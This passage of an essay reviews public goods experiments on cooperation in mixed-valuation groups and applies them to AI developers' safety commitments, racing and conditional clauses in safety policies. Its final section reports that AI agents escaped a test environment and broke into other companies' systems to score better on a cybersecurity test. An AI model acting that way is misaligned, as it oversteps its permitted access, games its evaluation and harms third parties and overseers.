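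In an experiment in Nottingham, 192 students played 18 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each round. Each player either kept 40 pence or contributed it, which paid both players the same amount. That amount was 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability, so each player received 0, 0.75 or 1.5 pence per penny contributed. One player in each pair, the leader, always knew the amount. In some sessions the other player, the follower, knew it too, and in some the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding.

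When the good is worth 30 pence, a player who contributes loses 10 pence but gives the partner 30. If the follower knows neither the good's value nor the leader's choice, the leader should keep the money. If the follower can see the leader contribute, the follower can infer that the good is worth either 30 or 60 pence. The average of these is 45, more than the 40 pence the follower could keep, so even a selfish follower should contribute. The leader then earns 60 pence instead of 40. Followers can trust this signal because a leader who contributed when the good was worth nothing would lose 40 pence, even if the follower contributed too.

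The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts:

| | Contributions not visible | Leader's contribution visible |
|---|---|---|
| Only leader knows the amount: leaders contribute at 30p | 15% | 75% |
| Only leader knows the amount: followers contribute at 30p | 29% | 64% |
| Both know the amount: leaders contribute at 30p | 16% | 27% |
| Both know the amount: followers contribute at 30p | 27% | 9% |

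Making the leader's choice visible raised total contributions by about half when only the leader knew the amount. When both players knew it, visibility had no significant effect on total contributions or earnings.

Some followers responded to the moral example at a cost to themselves. When leader and follower both knew that the good was worth 30 pence, followers matched a leader's contribution a third of the time and never contributed if the leader had not. But a leader who gives up 10 pence for a one-in-three chance of gaining 30 only breaks even on average. Most leaders did not contribute, which gave their followers a good reason to keep their money too.

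A leader's example works partly because it is a vague signal of what the good is worth. A selfish follower who learned that the good was worth exactly 30 pence would stop contributing, so a leader who could reveal the exact value might get less cooperation than one who could only set an example.

Both players in a pair always had the same return, so the result is limited evidence about mixed groups. A follower who sees a high-valuation partner contribute learns that the partner values the good, but learns little about their own valuation if the two are unrelated. This kind of leadership should therefore work best when people are uncertain about a benefit they largely share, and worst when they already know their interests differ.

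Players in the experiment by Potters and colleagues also changed partners every round, so a leader could not build up goodwill, and moral example was less likely to work than it would be in a lasting group. In the Munich experiment, where groups stayed together, leaders still achieved little.

### Talking before contributing

Talk lets players propose an amount for each member and explain why, which they can't do with a single contribution. In the experiment by Gangadharan and colleagues, some groups chatted anonymously online at regular intervals. They could promise anything, but no promise was binding. Players could also reward one another with money.

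Talk raised cooperation and earnings in both types of group, but in mixed groups cooperation rose only 38 percent as much as in uniform groups, and earnings 57 percent as much. Nearly all the mixed groups agreed on a rule, but most chose one that gave up some of their total earnings to reduce inequality.

Rewards let them equalise earnings without that sacrifice. Suppose six people have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each of three members and 0.2 to each of the other three. If everyone gives everything, the high-valuation members earn 48 each and the others 24. Rewards were worth three times what the giver spent, so if each high-valuation member then spends 6 tokens on rewards for the low-valuation members, all six can end up with 42. If the group instead equalises earnings by asking the low-valuation members to give only 5 tokens each while the others still give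 20, everyone gets 30.

In practice, players spread their rewards fairly evenly among members, regardless of each member's returns. The high-valuation players had earned their position by doing better in an earlier task, which may have made them less willing to compensate the others. A low-valuation player who gave everything would also have had to trust partners to reward them after the partners had already benefited.

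*Sustaining cooperation in heterogeneous groups* (Robbett, 2016) removed the conflict over earnings and left only the problem of working out who should give what. Each group had two "high demanders" and one "low demander", and each player had 4 tokens. A high demander earned the most by giving 2 tokens and a low demander by giving none, but the group did best if the high demanders gave all 4 and the low demander gave 2. Each player earned 50 points if everyone was selfish and 80 if everyone did what was best for the group.

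In one experiment, with 153 students, players saw how much each partner gave but not the partner's type. A contribution of 2 tokens could therefore come from a generous low demander or a selfish high demander. In the other, with 120 students, types were visible. Selfish players would give 4 tokens per group, and the best total was 10. Groups actually gave:

| | Types hidden | Types visible |
|---|---|---|
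| No talk, punishment or fines | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Chat, without mentioning types | 6.5 | – |
| Unrestricted chat | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Punishment by other players | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Automatic fines and bonuses | 9.1 | 9.4 |

Unrestricted chat worked very well, but punishment did not raise total giving significantly. When players could not see who was a high or low demander, they seldom punished anyone who gave 2 tokens, so selfish high demanders escaped punishment and low demanders received about 70 percent of it. Showing this information helped some groups, and 4 of 11 stayed close to the best total throughout. In the others, many high demanders refused to give more than 2 tokens and often punished their partners after being punished.

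The instructions explicitly allowed high demanders to lie in the chat by claiming to be low demanders. Most players announced their type in the first round, and only two of them lied. The two groups with a liar gave about half as much as the others. Robbett notes that players might learn to lie if they played repeatedly with new partners.

Talk seems to have helped by letting players agree on the best contribution for each type. In the chat records, 18 of 22 groups did so when they could discuss types freely, compared with only one of the 11 groups that could not mention types.

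The automatic scheme fined players who gave less than their partners' average and paid the money to those who gave more. Under this scheme, each member earned the most by making the contribution that was best for the group. But the scheme did not distinguish between low and high demanders, so a low demander who made that contribution still paid a fine of 12 points every round and earned 68, while the high demanders earned 86. Low demanders considered this unfair.

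Robbett's groups came much closer to the best total than the mixed groups in Gangadharan and colleagues' experiment did. The games differ in many ways, including group size and the incentive to give, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the view that talk helps players understand what to do more than it helps them accept unequal earnings.

### Voting on a binding rule

In *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014) let groups adopt binding rules, unlike promises made in a chat, which players can break. Each group had three members with 20 tokens each, and voted on a single proposed rule. If all three accepted it, the computer made everyone contribute the required amount. Otherwise, the group played the ordinary game.

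In the mixed groups, two members had a return of 0.75 per token contributed and one had 0.5. In the uniform groups, everyone had a return of two-thirds, so a contributed token was worth the same in total to both types of group. One rule required 20 tokens from everyone. The other required 20 from two members and 8 from the third, who in mixed groups was the member with the 0.5 return.

| Type of group | Rule | Members who must give 20 in both rules earn | Third member earns | Group earns |
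|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 20 from everyone | 45 | 30 | 120 |
| Mixed | 20, 20 and 8 | 36 | 36 | 108 |
| Uniform | 20 from everyone | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Uniform | 20, 20 and 8 | 32 | 44 | 108 |

Players cast more than 90 percent of their votes for whichever rule made earnings equal. About 40 percent of low-valuation members rejected the rule that everyone should give 20, although it would have earned them 10 tokens more than if nobody gave. In uniform groups, about 45 percent rejected the rule with unequal contributions.

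Under Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, a low-valuation member values the equal-contribution rule at 30 − 15*α*, where *α* measures how much the member dislikes being behind. This is less than the 20 tokens from a game without contributions only if *α* is above 0.67, well over the average of 0.43 from earlier research. So either many people strongly dislike being behind, or the high rejection rate has a further explanation. Low-valuation members may have thought they would lose little by rejecting the rule. A member who expected each partner to give 10 tokens voluntarily could reject it, give nothing and still earn 30.

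Self-interest explains the high-valuation members' votes less well. They would have earned 45 under equal contributions, yet they overwhelmingly accepted a rule that paid them 36. However, each group voted on only one rule, so members could not choose between the two. If they had been able to hold out for the rule they preferred, the two types might have blocked each other.

Kube and colleagues required unanimity so that no one could stay outside the agreement and free-ride on it. They argue that this makes fair rules easier to adopt than when players can opt out. But unanimity also lets one person veto a rule that would benefit everyone. If each of three members independently accepts a proposal 90 percent of the time, it passes only 73 percent of the time. Voting and enforcement were also free in the experiment, so it shows which rules people will accept if somebody else can guarantee compliance.

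### When some members bind only themselves

A group that cannot get everyone to agree may still form a coalition, in which some members commit to contributing and the rest remain free. Suppose *k* players with the same return *r* agree to give all their tokens. For each token a member gives, the *k* members together put *k* tokens into the group account, and the member gets back *k × r*. The coalition therefore earns its members more than if nobody gave only when

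*k × r > 1*

With a return of 0.5, two members just break even and three come out ahead. With a return of 0.3, three members get back only 0.9 per token, so the coalition needs four. If each player has 20 tokens and outsiders give nothing, the earnings are:

| Coalition members | Member, return 0.5 | Outsider, return 0.5 | Member, return 0.3 | Outsider, return 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 12 | 32 |
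| 3 | 30 | 50 | 18 | 38 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 24 | 44 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |

An outsider with the same return always earns 20 tokens more than a member, because both receive the same amount from the group account and the outsider also keeps the endowment. An outsider who values the good less can still earn more than the members. If three players with a return of 0.5 form a coalition, each earns 30 tokens, while an outsider with a return of 0.3 earns 38. Members earn more than that outsider only if the coalition has more than five members.

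Even then, the outsider would lose by joining. A player with a return of 0.3 who adds 20 tokens to the group account gets only 6 back, and so loses 14 however large the coalition already is. A player gains by joining only if the coalition would otherwise collapse. With a return of 0.5, for example, the third member of a three-player coalition earns 30 by joining and 20 if refusing makes the other two withdraw. Members can create this incentive by committing only on the condition that at least three players join. But if four players could fill the three places, each would prefer that the other three join.

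In the four-player example with returns of 0.5 and 0.3, the two high-valuation players only break even if they alone give everything, and a low-valuation player gains from giving everything only if all four do. Either low-valuation player can therefore block an agreement to give everything, even though it would leave all four better off. The high-valuation pair could solve this by asking less of a third member. If one low-valuation player joins and gives 10 tokens instead of 20, all three members earn 25 each and the outsider earns 35.

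Detemple and Kosfeld (2023), in *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, point to this inequality between participants and outsiders as a basic feature of voluntary commitments when nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits. Larger groups appear to make the problem much worse. In a later experiment, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that players almost never formed such institutions when groups had eight or twelve members instead of four. The coalition condition alone does not predict this, because at a given return a larger group has more potential members but needs no more participants to make a coalition profitable. However, a larger group also has more players who can hope that others will join.

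## How well student subjects stand in for firms and governments

Apart from some online workers and the Sri Lankan farmers, nearly everyone in the experiments so far was a student who decided alone, played for a small sum and had only a few partners. Firms and governments decide through committees, employ experienced negotiators and have far more to lose. Experimenters have tested most of these differences one at a time, usually in groups where every member got the same return from the good. Their results therefore give some indication of whether firms and governments would cooperate more or less than students, but only indirect evidence about high-valuation players.

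### Decisions by teams

Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) compared individuals with teams of three in a repeated game in *Teams in a public goods experiment with punishment*. Teams decided either by majority or unanimously. An earlier version of the paper, *Teams contribute more and punish less* (2016), reports that teams gave more than individuals when nobody could punish. The first version, *Teams Punish Less* (2013), reports that teams also punished less and earned more under both decision rules.

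Kamei and Tabero (2021) also found that teams sustained cooperation better than individuals when groups could use sanctions, but they attribute this to teams using punishment more effectively. In a later version of the study, Kamei and Tabero (2022) report that teams punished low contributors more often than individuals did. When groups voted on a formal scheme of fines, teams were also much more likely to choose fines high enough to deter free-riding. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because teams that rarely punish contributors could punish free-riders more often and still punish less overall.

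Both experiments suggest that teams cooperate more than individuals do. But the members of a laboratory team want much the same thing, while a government's finance and environment ministries may value the same good very differently.

### Legislators and climate negotiators

*How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?* (Butler and Kousser, 2015) compares 37 state legislators from the western United States with 31 Yale undergraduates who played the same game, at tables of four or five. Each player could take up to 100 points from a fund that began with 100 points per player. The experimenters doubled whatever was left and divided it equally among the players, so leaving a point in the fund was like contributing a point that returned 0.5 points to each player at a table of four, or 0.4 at a table of five. Over six versions of the game, legislators left an average of 83.6 points and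 students 74.8, a difference that was significant only at the 10 percent level.

The legislators had several reasons to appear generous. Their programme had told them before the game that it was about building trust and cooperation, and they played face to face with people they would meet again. They also couldn't keep their winnings, which went to a public university of their choice at one dollar per 100 points. The students played for universities too, so the donations don't explain the gap between the two groups, but they may have made both more generous.

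Talk worked well in several student experiments but had less effect on the legislators. A four-minute discussion reduced the amount students took from 24 points to 9, but reduced the amount legislators took only from 16 to 12, which was not a significant change. Legislators had less room to improve because they took less to begin with.

Climate negotiators also seem to care more about fairness than students do. For *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt recruited 116 people who had taken part in international climate policy. The participants made two series of choices about dividing money with a stranger, rather than playing a public goods game. The experimenters used these choices to estimate two parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function: *α*, the dislike of having less than the other person, and *β*, the dislike of having more. For example,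 someone who would rather both people get 100 dollars than get 200 dollars and leave the other person with nothing has a *β* of at least 0.5.

The negotiators' average *β* was 0.59, compared with 0.36 among students in a similar study, and their average *α* was 0.37, compared with 0.09. Some of this difference may come from who took part. Only about 8 percent of the people invited took part, and the experimenters knew who they were. Dannenberg and colleagues also excluded many participants' answers from the averages because they were inconsistent. About 60 percent of the students were economists, compared with roughly 10 percent of the negotiators.

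A second wave brought the total to 155 people, with averages of 0.561 for *β* and 0.394 for *α*. Dannenberg (2011), in *On the Provision of Global Public Goods*, applies these averages to a public goods game in which everyone has the same return *m*. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player contributes only if *m* + *β* is above 1, so the average negotiator needs a return above about 0.44, while the average student, with a *β* of 0.355, needs one above about 0.65.

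Even then, the negotiator will not contribute if too many partners are sure to free-ride. Contributions can last only if

*share of partners who free-ride < (m + β − 1) / (α + β)*

At a return of 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.33 for the average negotiator, slightly less than one partner in three. In a group of four, one certain free-rider would therefore be just enough to stop this negotiator from giving. But more than 60 percent of the participants had an *α* of zero. With the same *β*, such a person could tolerate one free-rider in the group, but not two. The model thus predicts that free-riders would make some high-valuation negotiators hold back but not others, even if all of them disliked being ahead equally.

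Negotiators also act on behalf of governments, which they did not expect to be more generous than themselves. Dannenberg asked participants how a group of delegates from their country would have made the same choices. Among participants with an above-average *β*, 37 percent expected the delegates to be more selfish than they were and 35 percent expected them to be the same. Among those below the average, 38 percent expected the delegates to be more selfish and about 20 percent expected them to be less selfish. Dannenberg therefore treats the negotiators' own preferences as an upper limit on how much their governments care about equality.

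A stronger concern for fairness can also make agreements harder to reach. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) studied 102 people from American government, business and policy organisations, with an average of 21 years' experience. Each played an ultimatum game over a lottery prize of 100 dollars. In this game, one player proposes how to divide the prize, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The professionals offered an average of 43 dollars and demanded at least 31. A comparison group of 132 students offered 39 and demanded 25.

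More experienced professionals made higher offers and higher demands. If they behaved similarly when voting on a binding contribution rule, those with low valuations would be even more likely than students to veto a rule that left them earning much less than the others, but those with high valuations might also propose fairer rules. Overall, the evidence suggests that professionals are somewhat more willing than students to contribute and less willing to accept unequal earnings.

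### Larger stakes

Playing for more money does not seem to change cooperation much by itself. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) cites an experiment by Kocher and others (2008) in which higher stakes raised neither contributions nor the punishment of free-riders. It also cites experiments in China, Colombia and Cambodia in which larger stakes increased contributions when players learned how they compared with others.

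Papamichalis and colleagues' own experiment involved 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Players earned between $3.75 and $11.09, roughly two to five days' income in a place where rural incomes are about $2 a day. Groups soon settled into either high or low contributions. If about 60 percent of members gave more than the norm early on, the group was very likely to finish with high contributions. Players switched from high to low contributions more often than from low to high.

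The villagers also matched one another closely. Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that a player's contribution rose almost one for one with what the partners had given in the previous round. This suggests that people still match contributions when the money matters to them, although the experiment had no low-stakes version for comparison.

Mokos (2024) found that participants in a threshold game about climate change cooperated more when they had to earn their endowment. This counts against the possibility that students are generous because the experimenter has just given them the money.

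None of these sums resembles what a government could lose in a catastrophe. In a climate game that Dannenberg describes, groups of six students, who began with 40 euros each, had to raise 120 euros over ten rounds. If they failed, there was a 50 percent chance that everyone would lose all their remaining money. The computer made each player's first three contributions, which left them with 34 euros each. Each player would finish with 20 euros if everyone then paid a fair share, and with 17 on average if nobody gave more. Half the groups failed. But preventing the loss cost almost as much as the expected loss, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that cost little to avoid relative to the harm.

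### Larger groups

Olson argued that large groups seldom provide public goods because each member gets so little from a contribution. To test this, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, linked four German university laboratories over the internet and had students play in groups of up to 100. In all, 5,160 students took part. They played ten rounds with 1.20 euros per round, and every member of a group had the same return. Each row below gives the averages for eight groups:

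| Group size | Return | Total value of a contributed token | Given in first round | Given in last round | Given over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 25.3% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

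Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave about as much as groups of 8 with a return of 0.25, with no significant difference between them. The total value of a token does not fully explain the pattern, since it was 2.0 both in groups of 8 and in groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, yet the small groups gave twice as much. Weimann and colleagues found that the return minus 1/*N* usually fitted better, where *N* is the number of members and 1/*N* is the lowest return at which giving does not reduce the group's total earnings. They think people cooperate more when this difference is larger because it is then more obvious that everyone gains if all contribute.

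The fall in a player's own cost cannot explain why a higher return had such a large effect. In groups of 100, raising the return from 0.02 to 0.04 increased average contributions by 70 percent, although it reduced the cost of giving a token only from 0.98 to 0.96. It also doubled the benefit to the other 99 members. If only one member's return doubled, that member's cost would fall by the same 2 percent, but the others would gain nothing extra. A high-valuation player in a very large group may therefore give hardly more than anyone else. Barr and colleagues' results with Sri Lankan farmers fit this expectation.

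These experiments suggest that large groups can cooperate about as well as small ones if the gain from cooperating is clear. But large groups may find it harder to reach agreements, since Detemple and Kosfeld's larger groups rarely formed binding institutions.

Members of large groups may also know less about what others are doing. *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2014) describes some groups in which players learned nothing about the others' behaviour and contributions declined less. People who imperfectly match others' contributions may keep giving for longer if they cannot see others free-riding.

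### Conduct outside the laboratory

Some evidence links behaviour in experiments to how communities manage real public goods. Papamichalis and colleagues cite Rustagi and others (2010), who studied groups that share forests in Ethiopia. Members kept contributing and following the rules where more were conditional cooperators and where the community devoted resources to monitoring. This supports the view that matching others' contributions is more than an effect of filling in tables in an experiment. But the cause could also run the other way, because people in a well-run forest group have good reason to expect cooperation and may bring that expectation to the game.

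The link is weaker for climate action. When experimenters had the same people play a standard, abstract public goods game and decide how much to give towards real cuts in carbon dioxide emissions, contributions in the game were a poor guide to real giving. The connection was stronger, especially among students, when the game's incentives more closely resembled those of cutting emissions. This makes a standard game less useful for predicting a particular person's conduct, but it may still be useful for studying how a change in incentives affects people on average. Members of a forest group also deal with one another repeatedly and can monitor what others do, so their situation is much more like a laboratory game than that of a person cutting emissions.

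Both comparisons show that it matters how closely the game resembles the real decision. Neither involves firms or governments, so they do not show whether organisations would cooperate more or less than students.

### Valuations that players cannot verify

In the laboratory, a high-valuation player does get a higher return from the public good, because the experimenter pays it. Outside the laboratory, people often disagree about what a public good is worth, and a partner who says it is worth little may be sincere, mistaken or looking for an excuse not to pay.

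In the Konstanz experiment, players in mixed groups gave only slightly less when they did not know their own return. But they knew that the two possible returns were equally likely, so they had no reason to disagree about the odds.

In one version of Butler and Kousser's game, only three of the five players knew whether the fund would triple (a return of 0.6) or grow by half (a return of 0.3). When it would grow only by half, the informed legislators took 39.4 points more than legislators did when everyone knew it would triple. Informed students also took more, but the difference was not significant. The uninformed players did not change their behaviour significantly, so there was no clear sign that they resented being left out.

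This suggests that people who privately know a good is worth little may stop contributing while others continue. The estimate is rough, because at most about 22 of the 37 legislators were informed and only some of those had the low return. Private knowledge can also help cooperation. In Potters and colleagues' experiment, leaders showed that the good was valuable by contributing to it.

In both experiments the informed players knew the good's true value. Disagreements are harder to resolve when each side thinks the other is wrong. A high-valuation player may see a partner's low contribution as free-riding when the partner sincerely believes the good is worth little. Setting an example may not help, because the partner can conclude that the high-valuation player is mistaken.

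Dannenberg suggests that such a difference in beliefs helps explain why the United States was more reluctant than Europe to adopt climate policies. Even if Americans cared as much about fairness as Europeans, they would have had little reason to contribute if they thought the return was low. The study found no significant differences in *β* between regions, which fits this account. But only about 6 percent of participants, some nine people, came from North America, so the result is weak evidence that American and European negotiators have the same preferences.

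Mokos provides more direct evidence that beliefs matter. Participants answered questions about their attitudes before the climate game, and those who thought their own actions were important and effective against climate change were more likely to cooperate. Their beliefs may have led them to give, but people who dislike paying for climate protection may also prefer to believe that their own efforts make no difference.

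## What worried AI developers and states can take from the experiments

An AI developer that delays a model for extra testing bears the losses from the delay, while its rivals and the public share any reduction in risk. The decision resembles a contribution in a public goods game, and a developer that fears a catastrophe resembles a player who values the good highly. People in and around the industry have made similar comparisons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes a change in its safety commitments to a "collective action problem". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the game, to the leading companies.

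### Safety work as a contribution

Developers can contribute by delaying a model, paying for tests and security that earn no revenue, or publishing safety research that rivals can use. Publishing gives away knowledge but need not slow a company down, whereas a delay may lose it customers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that when Anthropic postponed work on its next model in November 2026, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects that included alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

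How much a developer gains from such work depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Its marginal return on a safety measure is

*mᵢ = (expected reduction in the probability of catastrophe × own loss from a catastrophe) / cost of the measure*

Suppose a measure costs 10 units and removes a tenth of the risk, and a catastrophe would cost any developer 1,000 units. A developer that puts the risk at 8 percent expects the measure to lower it by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth 8 units, so its return is 0.8 per unit spent. A rival that puts the risk at 1 percent has a return of 0.1, although a catastrophe would cost it just as much. A developer that put the risk at 12 percent would have a return of 1.2 and would do best to pay for the measure even if nobody else did.

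Some people in the industry hold beliefs in that range. Trent (2026) describes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* how an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and how Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, then put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. But Hubinger's estimate is not Anthropic's, and nobody knows how much a given measure reduces the risk.

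The formula counts only the developer's own losses. Most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that gives weight to their losses is acting more like an altruistic player than a high-valuation one. Experimenters can tell the two apart because they set each player's return, but outsiders can see only how a company behaves.

### Where the comparison fails

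Contributing to a public goods game leaves a player with less money, but a developer that slows down may also lose customers, staff and investors to a rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's delay of at least six weeks "substantial" for this reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He said that only a few months usually separate the American developers, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six months to a year.

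The linear game also adds contributions together, so 20 tokens from one player are worth as much as five from each of four. Published research adds up in roughly this way. But if a single careless developer can cause the catastrophe, safety depends on whoever does least, which economists call a weakest-link good. In that case, a developer that lowers its precautions to match its least careful rival saves money and loses little safety. It would look exactly like a conditional cooperator, even if it had no resentment or sense of fairness.

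Anthropic argues that a contribution can backfire: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The experiments don't test this possibility, because in a linear game with a social dilemma each extra token always raises the group's total earnings. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and it holds only if that company is more careful than whoever would take its place.

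Developers also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A rival that thinks it is safe will not regard its own refusal to slow down as free-riding, and may see another company's sacrifice as a mistake. In the experiments, leaders persuaded followers most when their contributions revealed a benefit that followers shared. A developer that slows down first would have less to reveal to a rival that has studied the same evidence and come to a different conclusion.

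### Four developers in a race

Four developers each have 20 units of effort to divide between making their models more capable and making them safer. A unit spent on capability is worth 1 to the developer that spends it. Each unit of safety work is worth 0.6 to each of the two worried developers and 0.1 to each of the two indifferent ones.

Members of a coalition gain by contributing everything if the number of members times their return is above 1. For the worried pair this is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so each finishes with 24 units instead of 20. They need a binding agreement, because either would do better by breaking a promise that the other kept. The indifferent developers have no reason to join, because each would finish with only 8 units even if all four developers contributed everything.

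Now suppose that falling behind is costly. For each unit by which a developer's safety work exceeds the average of the other three, it loses *d* units in market position, and a developer that does less than the others' average gains at the same rate. With *n* developers, *k* of whom contribute everything, a member with return *r* comes out ahead of a world without safety work only if

*k × r > 1 + d × (n − k) / (n − 1)*

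The worried pair meet this condition only if *d* is below 0.3. With *d* at 0.5, the four developers finish with:

| Who contributes everything | Each worried developer, no penalty | Each worried developer, with penalty | Indifferent developer that contributes, with penalty | Indifferent developer that does not, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 | – | 20 |
| Both worried developers | 24 | 17.3 | – | 30.7 |
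| Both worried and one indifferent | 36 | 32.7 | 2.7 | 36 |
| All four | 48 | 48 | 8 | – |

An agreement that was worthwhile for the pair now leaves them worse off than doing nothing. If one indifferent developer joined, the worried ones could bear a penalty of up to 2.4 per unit, eight times as much as before. If all four contributed, nobody would fall behind and there would be no penalty, so competition harms a partial agreement far more than a universal one.

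The indifferent developers still have to be paid or compelled to contribute. If everyone contributes, each worried developer finishes 28 units above the starting point and each indifferent one finishes 12 below it. All four would be better off if each worried developer paid slightly more than 12 units to a different indifferent one. The payments could be computing power or safety tools. Players in Gangadharan and colleagues' experiment could have compensated their partners in a similar way, but they seldom directed their rewards to the members who gained least.

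The penalty also makes it hard to tell worried developers from indifferent ones, since an observer may see both do no safety work. Acting alone, a worried developer loses 0.4 on each unit of safety work without the penalty and 0.9 with it, the same as an indifferent developer loses when there is no race.

The penalty also makes it harder to lead by example. Without it, a worried developer gains from leading if its three rivals together add more than 0.67 units for each unit it contributes. With the penalty, they must add more than 1.17. High-valuation leaders in Yu and Kocher's experiment drew about 0.92 tokens from their followers for each extra token they contributed, which would be enough without the penalty but not with it. Those followers also valued the good much more than the indifferent developers do here.

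These figures all assume that each developer's safety work adds to a shared total. If safety depended instead on the least careful developer, the worried pair's 40 units would achieve nothing, and both of them would finish with zero even without a penalty.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the race itself, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but this makes a disaster more likely if that team wins. More teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. The danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The race happens only once and has one winner, so teams cannot reciprocate restraint later, as players can in a repeated public goods game. The model still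 gives worried developers a reason to distinguish between revealing how careful they are, which lets others match them, and revealing how far ahead they are.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

The main commitment in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, did not depend on what other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, although readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

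Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix on competitors, and the version that took effect on 8 July contains these commitments:

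| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
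| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that automated research is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

The second commitment is the closest to conditional cooperation, but it depends on the least careful competitor instead of the average. A laboratory player who matched the average of partners giving 20, 20 and 0 tokens would still give 13.3, but one careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from this commitment entirely. Under the first commitment, Anthropic would do more when its rivals are far behind, which is when it loses least by waiting. The own-return explanation fits this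 better than matching does.

The four-developer example predicts that worried developers will hold back when competitors are close and at least one is careless. None of the commitments requires a delay in that situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, and it revised the policy in April to clarify this. It also concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

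OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published conditional language of their own. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its required safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival, so it could lower its safeguards only part of the way to the rival's level. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind called the safety of the most advanced AI a global public good and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

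### Why the wording cannot reveal the motive

Companies could write such a clause in the same words for different reasons. One might be willing to be careful only if others are, another might want an excuse to drop an expensive promise, and a third might believe that precautions achieve little when a rival takes none.

The timing of Anthropic's policy change does not show its motive either. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". On that account, it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, much as Fischbacher and Gächter's players based their contributions on what they expected from their partners. But a company that wanted to get out of its promise would also have reason to withdraw it before having to keep it.

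Developers' conduct would reveal more about their motives. If every rival became careful, a self-interested developer would be tempted to move ahead while they waited, whereas a conditional cooperator would match them. If rivals became careless, a developer concerned about risk should keep any precaution that protects people even when others don't take it, such as safeguards against the misuse of its own models. A developer that insisted on reciprocity might drop even these safeguards. Anthropic plans to maintain safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its rivals do. That fits concern about risk, but also self-interest if dropping them would damage its business.

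### The 2026 calls for pacing

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies' systems to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed a week later. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports over 1,200 signatories from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

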